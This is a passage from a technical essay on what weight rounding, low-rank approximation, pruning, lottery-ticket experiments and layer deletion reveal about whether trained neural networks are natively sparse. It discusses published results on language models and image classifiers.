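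The problem in this example affects actual rounding less than it affects curvature. If a and b each have their own scale, the rounding errors grow and shrink with the weights, so the damage is the same for both settings. Other ways of rewriting a network do change the damage. Some rounding methods first rotate the weight matrices, which preserves the function but spreads out the outliers so that the weights are easier to round. Tolerance to rounding therefore depends partly on the function and partly on how the weights represent it.

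Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions, offers a way around the problem. It replaces curvature with volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. At a bowl-shaped minimum, where the loss curves upward in all d directions, each direction allows a width proportional to √ε, so λ is d/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. In the two-weight example, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a solution, and only moving across the curve changes the loss. So λ is ½ at both settings, although the strip of good settings is narrower at the second. Smoothly reparameterizing the weights changes c but not λ.

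Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this exponent to rounding. A grid with spacing h divides the weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell is to fit within the region of low loss, its volume can't exceed V(ε), and the number of bits needed per weight is then roughly

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

They present this as an informal argument, since a cell with a small enough volume could still stick out of the region.

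They tested the idea on checkpoints of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats, and they estimated λ separately. The relationship between the two quantities was close to linear over a large part of training (R² of 0.98 or more). Replacing weight matrices with low-rank ones gave a looser relationship, which levelled off late in training for the largest model.

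The result supports the idea that rounding measures a real kind of complexity, but both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate to some extent even if neither affected the other. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to the method's settings, and a rise of 0.5 nats is much larger than the small ε for which the theory holds. Even a perfect estimate of λ wouldn't show whether the network is sparse, because λ measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights, and a network could satisfy a loose constraint with thousands of small contributions.

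### Does longer training use up the slack?

If training keeps adding information to the weights, there should be less and less room for rounding. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern in models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded. They fitted the damage with

ΔL = C·(D^0.51/N^0.34)·e^(−P/γ)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C and γ are constants. According to this fit, doubling the training data increases the damage by about 42%, and doubling the model's size reduces it by about 21%. With enough data, further training made the rounded model worse, because the damage grew faster than the original model improved. The pattern also appeared with AWQ and plain rounding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training compresses more information into the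 weights or makes the loss more sharply curved, but they label their longer discussion of the causes speculative. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think these experiments didn't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, it stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. During that period, the damage from rounding rose early on and then stayed roughly constant. It rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

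They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on 12 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was similar in every case. As the learning rate fell, the trace of the Hessian rose sharply, much as expected from the second-order estimate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found the same link in five language models, estimating sharpness by adding random noise to the weights.

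The amount of data may still matter in some cases. Kumar and colleagues tried a different learning-rate schedule on their smallest model, and the damage still grew with more data. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested a 70-million-parameter model, the damage still grew, though more slowly, under a constant learning rate with a late drop. Very small models trained for very long may run out of capacity, but for large models the schedule looks like the better explanation.

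Developers can also train models to tolerate rounding. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that pretraining towards flatter minima made models more robust to rounding and random noise. The gains can be modest. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), rounding a 70-million-parameter model to 4 bits raised its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 10.96% after ordinary training and by 10.20% after the best sharpness-aware training.

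Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that models with similar validation loss could differ in how well they tolerated rounding simply because one had trained with a higher learning rate. This makes it harder to infer how a network computes from its tolerance to rounding. Perhaps those models also computed differently, but the rounding test can't show that.

### How much does a weight store?

A more direct approach is to measure how much information a model can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on made-up facts and found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which held even after rounding the weights to 8 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on random data, which models can only memorize, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

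At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of facts, while its 16-bit weights take up 112 billion bits. Most of that storage isn't needed for memorised facts. The estimates also fit the common experience that 4 bits per weight are usually enough and 3 often aren't, but I wouldn't conclude much from this match. The experiments measure different kinds of information in models filled to capacity, and a model trained on ordinary text also has to store whatever it uses to generalise.

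If weights can be rounded or made low-rank with little loss in performance, the model has spare storage. The amount of spare storage is the number of bits the weights could do without, which doesn't determine how many weights take part in any one prediction.

### Training with 4 bits or fewer

By 2026, developers had moved from rounding finished models to training large models with 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with the 4-bit format NVFP4 throughout pretraining. Switching a copy to 8 bits near the end improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on benchmarks. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), researchers branched off copies at three points and continued training them in 16 bits. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was within 0.4% of theirs. Under the plain power law from the previous section, a 0.4% difference in loss is equivalent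 to training with about 6% less compute. But the copies had trained in 4 bits until they branched off, so they only approximate a model trained in 16 bits from the start.

The finished models also perform well at low precision. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a 4-bit version of one model solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the 16-bit version got the same score. The 4-bit version scored 2.4 points lower on one other agentic benchmark and 1.9 points higher on another.

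However, the "4-bit training" that *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes is only partly 4-bit. It rounds numbers to 4 bits just before multiplying them, but keeps the model's weights in 16 bits and a master copy in 32. The master copy is useful because most training updates are much smaller than a 4-bit rounding step. Without it, rounding would erase many of the updates and the weights would hardly change.

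Some layers need more precision even for the multiplications. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. With the last 15% of layers in 16 bits, the best recipe's loss after 1 trillion tokens was less than 1.2% above the 16-bit baseline for the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it for the larger one. With every layer in 4 bits, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens, which a test that stopped at 100 billion would have missed.

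Ternary models go further and allow each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1, apart from a shared scale, which is about 1.58 bits (log₂3) per weight. Such models can be quite capable. For example, *BitMTP* (2026) lists a score of 79% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K for a ternary model with 4 billion parameters. Measuring how much the constraint hurts performance requires comparing a ternary model with an otherwise identical full-precision one. *TernaryLM* (2026) did this with 132 million parameters and got a perplexity of 58.4 for the ternary model and 28.3 for the full-precision one, a gap of 0.73 nats. But both models were trained on only 13 million tokens of children's stories, far too few to predict the gap at scale.

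Kumar and colleagues describe low-precision training as reducing a model's effective parameter count, so a model with fewer bits per weight behaves like a smaller one. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same kind of formula. Kumar and colleagues predicted that models trained below 4 bits would need to be more than four times larger to reach the same loss. They also note that successful ternary models use modified architectures and training schedules to stay stable.

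A ternary network with many zero weights is sparse, but it became sparse by adapting to the constraint. Its success is therefore not evidence that an ordinary network was already close to ternary.

### Low-rank approximation

Another way to limit a weight matrix is to reduce its rank. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ …

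Each piece takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value mᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero mᵢ. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, keeping only the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r.

People use "low-rank" for three different claims about a network. One is that a weight matrix W is itself close to low-rank, in which case dropping its smaller singular components changes the layer's output little for any input of ordinary size.

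Whether activations are low-rank depends on the inputs that reach the matrix W. If those inputs all lie close to the span of a few directions, much of W has little effect on the output, even if W has full rank. This can change with different inputs, such as the new bracket patterns that Friedman and colleagues tried.

The last claim, about updates, motivates LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to finetune large models by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes W and learns a change to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the update has rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096.

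| Matrix | Numbers to store | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original W | 16,777,216 | 4,096, if W has full rank |
| Rank-8 approximation of W | 65,536 | 8 |
| Rank-8 update BA | 65,536 | 8 |
| Finetuned matrix W + BA | 16,777,216 | At least 4,088 |

A rank-8 update BA to a full-rank 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W needs only 0.4% as many numbers as W. But the finetuned model uses W + BA, which still has a rank of at least 4,088, because adding a rank-8 matrix can lower the rank of W by at most 8. So when a rank-8 update works, it shows that a small change was enough to adapt the model to a new task. Testing whether a rank-8 approximation could replace W + BA would be a different experiment.

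### How few numbers can finetune a model?

LoRA grew out of work on intrinsic dimension, which measures how many numbers one has to adjust to solve a task. Researchers fix the pretrained weights θ₀ and a random matrix R, and train only a short vector z:

θ = θ₀ + Rz

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that reaches a chosen level of performance. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues that 200 numbers were enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to reach 90% of the performance of full finetuning on one task.

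Those 200 numbers work only because the pretrained model, θ₀, already contains most of what the task needs. They specify a small change to that model, and Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the intrinsic dimension relates to the complexity of the whole model. Moving in a random direction in weight space generally changes every weight, and usually changes each matrix at full rank. A task can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension even when its update is neither sparse nor low-rank.

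### When removing components helps

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced LASER, a method that replaces a single weight matrix in a trained network with a low-rank approximation. For each task, they searched for the matrix and rank that worked best. On CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue, the best choice raised the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 13.1% to 24.0% without retraining.

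Severe cuts to attention matrices made little difference. Cuts to the MLPs did harm in the early layers but helped in the later ones, with the largest gains on facts that appeared rarely in the training data.

The components that LASER discards did contribute to the model's predictions. Removing them raised GPT-J's perplexity on its own training text from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, a loss increase of about 0.04 nats. Sharma and colleagues also ran the model with only the discarded components, on questions that it had answered correctly only after LASER. The model answered with common words such as "the" and "of", or with a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another language. They suggest that the full matrix combines conflicting answers, and that this leads the model to output a common word.

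*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) supports this reading with evidence that MLP layers tend to supply words that often follow the previous one, such as a generic word after "in". Truncating these layers weakens that tendency, so the model can answer from the context instead. The tendency is useful for ordinary text, so LASER removes a working part of the network, but one that is harmful on tests where the answer is never a common word.

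The size of the benefit also depends on the task. GPT-J improved from 70.9% to 97.5% at identifying gender from short biographies, even though its loss on that task got worse. On HotPotQA, whose questions need several facts, accuracy went from 19.6% to 19.5%. Sharma and colleagues chose each cut on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, which reduces the risk that a cut was chosen because it did well by chance. Still, a cut chosen for one task doesn't show that the matrix is close to low-rank for everything the model does. And since LASER usually changes one matrix among many, the residual stream can carry information around the changed matrix.

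### Dense networks can pass these tests too

Rounding after training gives the best evidence here, because the network is not retrained to compensate. It supports the claim that trained networks tolerate noise in their weights and have spare storage. But a dense network should also have this tolerance. In the neuron example, the error was 11.5% when the output depended on one weight and 0.2% when 4,096 weights contributed equally. Rounding should do more harm to a network that relies on a few weights.

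A network with discrete weights can still perform a continuous computation. A neuron whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 can output a continuous range of values because its inputs vary continuously. To show that a network computes in discrete steps, one would have to restrict its activations.

Low rank and sparsity are also different properties. A matrix filled entirely with ones has rank 1, but every output depends on every input. A 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix, which copies each input to one output, is sparse because only one in 4,096 of its entries is nonzero, but it has full rank. A low-rank approximation can reproduce the first matrix exactly but would lose most of the second.

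## What does it show when most weights or whole layers can be removed?

Rounding leaves every weight in place, so a network can tolerate it while still using all of its weights. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole layers. If the network still works afterwards, this doesn't show that the removed parts were doing little, because the choice of which parts to keep can itself supply much of the solution, and the remaining parts can take over work that the removed ones did.

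### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1989, instead estimates how much removing each weight would increase the loss, and removes the weights with the smallest estimates. The estimate is ½hw², where w is the weight and h is the curvature of the loss with respect to w, so the method may keep a small weight if the loss is sensitive to it.

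Magnitude pruning works well on many image classifiers but badly on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, before performance suffered. Removing 50% raised the model's perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000.

A likely reason is that a few activations in large models are about 100 times larger than typical ones. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 and a weight of 1 on an input of 1. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which loses a contribution of 10 and keeps a contribution of 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, fixed this with a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the size of its input:

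score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how large input j is over a small sample of text. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output without changing the others.

SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain. It goes through the network one layer at a time, looking for a mask M (a pattern of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep) and new weights Ŵ that change the layer's outputs as little as possible:

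minimise ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

Suppose two inputs have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If SparseGPT removes the weight w₁ on the first input, it can add 0.9w₁ to the weight on the second to replace most of the lost contribution to the output. This leaves only 19% of the squared error that removing w₁ without the adjustment would cause.

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods at 50% sparsity, where half the weights are zero. They measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The last two columns below are for Wanda.

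| Model | Original perplexity | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Rise in loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | 0.25 nats | 60.0% → 54.2% |
| LLaMA 30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.31 | 5.24 | 0.09 nats | 65.4% → 63.6% |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 0.25 nats | 67.0% → 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0.24 nats | 67.1% → 67.0% |

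Pruning barely reduced the accuracy of the two largest LLaMA models, but it raised the loss of the 65-billion-parameter model as much as that of the 7-billion-parameter one. Frantar and Alistarh concluded that larger models are easier to prune, and in the OPT family this held for perplexity too. SparseGPT raised perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85 in the smallest OPT model and slightly lowered it, from 8.35 to 8.21, in the largest. In the LLaMA models, the pattern is clear only for accuracy.

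These methods from 2023 fail at higher sparsity. LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 84.50 after Wanda removed 70% of its weights. Adjusting the remaining weights reduced this to 29.65, a loss still 1.65 nats per token above the original model's.

### Half the weights can still be a lot

Wanda is a frozen test because the surviving weights keep their values. Sun and colleagues take its success as evidence that large language models contain exact sparse subnetworks (a subnetwork is what remains of a network after some weights are set to zero). But a network with half its weights is not very sparse. A neuron with 4,096 inputs still adds up 2,048 products, so a network that spreads its computation over thousands of small contributions could pass this test, as long as half of them matter less than the rest.

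The removed half of LLaMA 7B's weights had contributed to its performance, since pruning them raised the loss by 0.25 nats. When Sun and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights, perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98. This reduced the rise in loss to 0.05 nats, so retraining reversed about four-fifths of it.

The failure at 70% is equally weak evidence against native sparsity, because a natively sparse model can use different parts for different inputs. If a model used a separate 1% of its weights for each of 100 subjects, permanently removing any weight would harm its performance on one of them.

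### Lottery tickets

Pruning can go much further if retraining follows. In small image classifiers, researchers had long been able to remove 90% of the weights this way without losing accuracy. However, training an equally sparse network from scratch usually gave worse results. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), the researchers asked whether the starting values of the weights made the difference. Their experiment had four steps:

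1. Give a dense network random starting weights, and save them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train again.

They usually repeated the last three steps for many rounds, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. After 15 rounds, about 3.5% of the original weights are left.

One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. With 21% of its weights, the reset network reached its lowest validation loss in 38% fewer training steps than the original. With 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, it still performed about as well as the original. They called such subnetworks winning tickets. They also found winning tickets in larger networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These tickets were up to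 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

As a control, "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" kept the tickets' pattern of connections but drew new random starting weights. The MNIST network then began to lose accuracy when 21% of its weights remained, whereas the tickets with their original starting weights didn't until about 2.9% remained. So the pattern of connections alone didn't explain the tickets' success.

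Frankle and Carbin also suggested that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights. If they are right, that would strongly support native sparsity, because a small subnetwork would perform the dense network's computation. But they called the idea an untested conjecture, and their experiment shows only that a sparse network can learn the task from a certain starting point, perhaps by solving it differently from the dense network.

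### What rewinding added

Resetting to the starting values stopped working on larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The reset subnetwork was 2.4 points less accurate than the full network and only 0.3 points more accurate than the same mask with new random weights.

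It did work if they rewound the weights to their values from slightly later, after the dense network had trained briefly. For ResNet-50, this meant five epochs (passes through the data), or about 5.5% of the training. For ResNet-20, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.8% was enough.

To explain the difference, they trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same starting point, showing them the data in different random orders. They then averaged the copies' weights in various proportions. If the blended networks were about as accurate as the copies, both copies had ended up in the same low-loss region. The very sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they passed this test, and rewinding their weights to a point slightly after the start of training made them pass.

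This suggests even more strongly that the results are about trainability. In the larger networks, pruning didn't find a ready-made ticket in the random weights, and the dense network first had to train for a while. A small theoretical model in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) also suggests this. In that model, a ticket consists of places in the network that start out close to the codes that training will build. The mask and the initial values together determine these places, but training still has to build the codes.

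### Good subnetworks in random networks

A mask can also make an untrained network perform well above chance. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that gave untrained networks 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10% for guessing. They concluded that "masking behaves like training".

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took this much further with edge-popup, a method that gives each random weight a score. The network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the loss on labelled photographs, while the weights keep their random values.

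A subnetwork containing 30% of the 69 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. This matches a normally trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more parameters than the subnetwork. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. The random weights in each layer differed only in sign, and the removed weights were set to zero, so the weights in each layer of the subnetwork had only three distinct values.

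The result is a serious problem for inferring a network's structure from how well it tolerates the removal of weights. The network computed nothing useful before the search for a mask, yet someone who saw only the outcome might conclude that 70% of its weights had been superfluous and that the real computation was in the other 30%.

Language tasks give similar results. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model whose layers all used the same random weights, each with a different mask. With word vectors from a trained model, it reached 98% of a small trained transformer's translation score on one dataset and 92% of a larger one's on another. The masks alone therefore made the layers compute different things.

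### Why such subnetworks exist

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a large enough random network will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that approximates a given target network. The target can be any network with l layers, ReLU neurons and weights within certain bounds. It is enough for the random network to have 2l layers and sufficiently many neurons in each. The subnetwork's output is then within ε of the target's on every input of bounded size, and the subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

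The proof approximates each weight of the target network using random weights. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.37. In the random network, a signal passes through two weights in a row, and their product acts like a single weight. If both are random numbers between −1 and 1, the product falls within 0.01 of 0.37 about 1% of the time. With 500 such paths, the chance that none comes that close is about 0.7%. The mask keeps a path that is close enough and removes the rest. The full proof uses two paths for each weight, because a ReLU passes only positive signals.

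With this construction, the number of paths grows in proportion to 1/ε, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as many paths. Later proofs need fewer paths because they add several together. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, and one of these is likely to have a sum very close to the desired weight. The number of paths then grows only with log(1/ε). *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to extend the proof to attention, and to whole transformers without normalisation (the rescaling steps between layers).

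### How much information a mask holds

A mask over n weights is a list of n yes-or-no choices. There are 2ⁿ such lists, so a mask can carry up to n bits. If it has to keep a fixed fraction p of the weights, the number of bits is roughly

log₂(number of masks) ≈ n·H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Share of weights kept | Bits per original weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.88 |
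| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

A mask that selects which 30% of the random Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights to keep can encode about 61 million bits, or 2.8 bits for each parameter of the trained ResNet-34 that the masked network matched. The previous section's estimates of how much a parameter can store, 2 to 3.6 bits, came from language models, so the comparison is rough, but the mask can hold about as much information as training could store in a network the size of ResNet-34.

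Choosing a mask by gradient descent on labelled data is therefore a form of training that adjusts millions of on-off switches instead of decimal numbers. Ramanujan and colleagues found their method worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They explain this by the number of possible masks, which is greatest at 50%.

The same point applies to the lottery tickets. A mask that keeps 3.6% of 266,000 weights can hold about 60,000 bits of information, or roughly six bits for each surviving weight. Frankle and Carbin chose the mask by looking at the trained weights, so it could preserve some of what the network had learned even though the weights themselves were reset.

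These numbers are upper limits, and how much of that capacity a mask uses depends on how researchers choose it. Wanda computes its mask from the trained weights and a little sample text with a simple formula, without searching for a mask that improves the model's predictions. Even with a single text sample, the pruned LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.66, not much worse than the 7.26 it had with 128. This method leaves little room for the mask to add a solution that the trained network lacks, so its success is much better evidence about that network than an optimised mask's would be.

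The size of the removable parts matters too. A layer with 4,096 neurons and 4,096 inputs has 16.8 million weights, so a mask over its weights can encode 16.8 million bits, while a mask over whole neurons can encode at most 4,096. Malach and colleagues proved that deleting individual weights can also achieve more than deleting whole neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, deleting whole neurons achieves no more than leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the output weights. Some functions that a single trained neuron can compute would require an enormous number of random ones.

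### Circuits found by optimising a mask

In interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out a task. One way to find one is to freeze a trained model, give each part a score, and optimise the scores until a small set of parts can do the task alone. This is essentially edge-popup on a trained network. If it succeeds, the selected parts can do the task, but the optimisation may have created that ability by combining unrelated parts.

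A mask that keeps 1% of a million weights can carry about 81,000 bits, and the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions take only 1,000, so the mask could simply encode the answers. Testing the circuit on new questions would expose memorisation, but it would not show that the original model worked this way, since the random Wide ResNet-50 also classified photographs that were not used to choose its mask.

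A better control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search finds an equally small and accurate circuit there, the circuit's accuracy comes mostly from the choice of mask. If the circuit in the trained model is much smaller, training must have contributed something useful. Masking large parts also reduces the risk that the mask itself creates the algorithm, because there are fewer choices to make. A model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads has 144 heads, so a mask over them carries at most 144 bits, which is far too few to build a complicated algorithm out of random parts.

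Researchers can also test whether the intact model relies on the circuit by deleting it, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did. But a small fall in performance is hard to interpret, and the reason is clearest when researchers delete a whole layer.

### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that a network can lose half its layers and still work on some tests. The choice of which layers to remove can encode little of the solution, because a mask over the layers of an 80-layer model carries at most 80 bits.

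Their method relies on the residual stream. If a block of layers barely changes the stream, the layers after it should receive nearly the same input when the block is missing. To find such a block, they compared the stream before it, x, with the stream after it, x′, using the angle between the two:

d = (1/π) arccos(x·x′ / (‖x‖‖x′‖))

A distance of 0 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0.5 means that they are perpendicular. Gromov and colleagues deleted the block with the smallest distance and connected its neighbours. They then optionally "healed" the model by finetuning it briefly on web text. The best blocks to delete were usually deep in the network, though deleting the last layer did a lot of harm.

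On the MMLU exam, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at about 45% to 55% of layers removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing the pruned models with brief fine-tuning made only a modest difference to these scores, so most of the tolerance was already present before fine-tuning.

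Without healing, the loss rose steeply at roughly the point where the exam scores collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily, even through the range where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. A healed model with half its layers could therefore still predict ordinary text fairly well after losing the ability to answer exam questions.

### Knowledge and multi-step reasoning

MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and the model only has to answer with a letter. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers hurt performance on GSM8K's mathematics problems and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. They suggest that the shallow layers are important for storing and retrieving knowledge, while the deeper ones do higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning.

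Later tests support the difference between tasks more clearly than the division between layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can severely damage a model's performance on GSM8K and HumanEval+, a programming test, while leaving its ability to summarise news articles mostly intact. The layers whose removal led to frequent arithmetic mistakes were deep in Qwen models but in the middle of Llama models. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy on mathematics questions when the researchers removed early or middle layers. So reasoning doesn't seem to happen only in the deep layers.

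As with rounding, part of the problem may be that errors accumulate over long answers. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to about 60%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes pruned models that find a promising answer and then recheck it repeatedly, much like the 3-bit models that kept writing "Wait".

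But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because the pruned models had also become worse at the individual steps. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also tested arithmetic without asking the model to write out any reasoning, and removing layers near the middle still caused substantial drops in performance.

### Later layers can compensate

A layer may perform important computation even if removing it barely reduces performance. When researchers delete one component, later components sometimes change their outputs in a way that compensates for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it happens without retraining. Two of the main papers on it are *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

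Freezing the remaining weights during a removal test prevents the network from learning a new workaround. But if the later layers learned during training to compensate for a missing signal, they can do so the first time a researcher removes weights or a layer.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two parts. The first outputs x, which normally equals the input u. The second reads both and outputs f, and the final result is their sum:

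y = x + f(x, u)

Setting x to zero can leave y unchanged in two ways. One is erasure, where f = −x. The second part always cancels the first, so y is zero with or without x. The other is self-repair, where f is zero as long as x = u, and f = u when x is missing, so y is always u. In normal operation the first part produces all of y, and the second is a backup that contributes only after x is removed. A removal experiment can't distinguish the two cases. McGrath and colleagues report that these simple circuits are surprisingly good models of what they saw in real language models.

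In ordinary use, a layer often seems to partly erase what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about 20% of the first. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training went on, so the model had learned it.

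Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. This matters for removal experiments. If the next layer cancels a fraction c of whatever the previous one writes, then

y = x − cx = (1 − c)x

If one layer writes x and the next reverses a fraction c of it, deleting the first layer also removes the reversal, so the result changes by only (1 − c)x. The partial cancelling of rounding errors in Qwen3-32B may have a similar cause, since a layer that reverses part of the previous layer's output would also reverse part of any error in it.

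Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so some compensation for a removed layer needs no learned mechanism. If deleting a layer makes the stream 20% shorter, the rescaling makes every remaining contribution 25% larger.

### Direct and total effects

The usual removal experiment measures a total effect, which is the change in the output when everything after the deleted part is free to respond. To measure the direct effect, researchers hold the outputs of all later layers at their original values, so that nothing can compensate. The two are related by

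total effect = direct effect + effect of the later layers' response

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the correct token's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities). When researchers delete the head, later layers add 1.7 more to that logit. The logit therefore falls by 0.3, and someone who looked only at this total effect would conclude that the head hardly mattered.

Measuring the direct effect is fairly easy in a transformer because the final residual stream is a sum. Apart from the rescaling, a component's direct effect on a token's logit is its output multiplied by that token's output weights. But direct effects can also mislead, because an early layer may write nothing that affects the logit directly yet supply information that every later layer needs.

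| What the part does | Fall in logit, later layers held fixed | Fall in logit, later layers free to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Writes the answer, with a backup | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Supplies information to later layers | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why researchers need both measurements. A small total effect is good evidence that a part did little only if its direct effect is small too. Even then, the part could have done its work by passing information to later layers. Both effects would still be small if another part supplied that information once the first was removed.

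One way to look for such a backup is to delete several parts together. If two layers can each supply the same fact, deleting either costs nothing, and deleting both loses the fact. In symbols, if Δ(S) is the rise in loss after removing a set of layers S, then in general

Δ(S₁ ∪ S₂) ≠ Δ(S₁) + Δ(S₂)

Removing one layer changes the inputs to all the later ones, which *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) describes as a known difficulty in pruning. Adding up the costs of single deletions can therefore badly underestimate the cost of removing several layers at once. It can also make every layer look dispensable when the network can spare only a few.

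## Are trained networks sparse before anyone constrains them?

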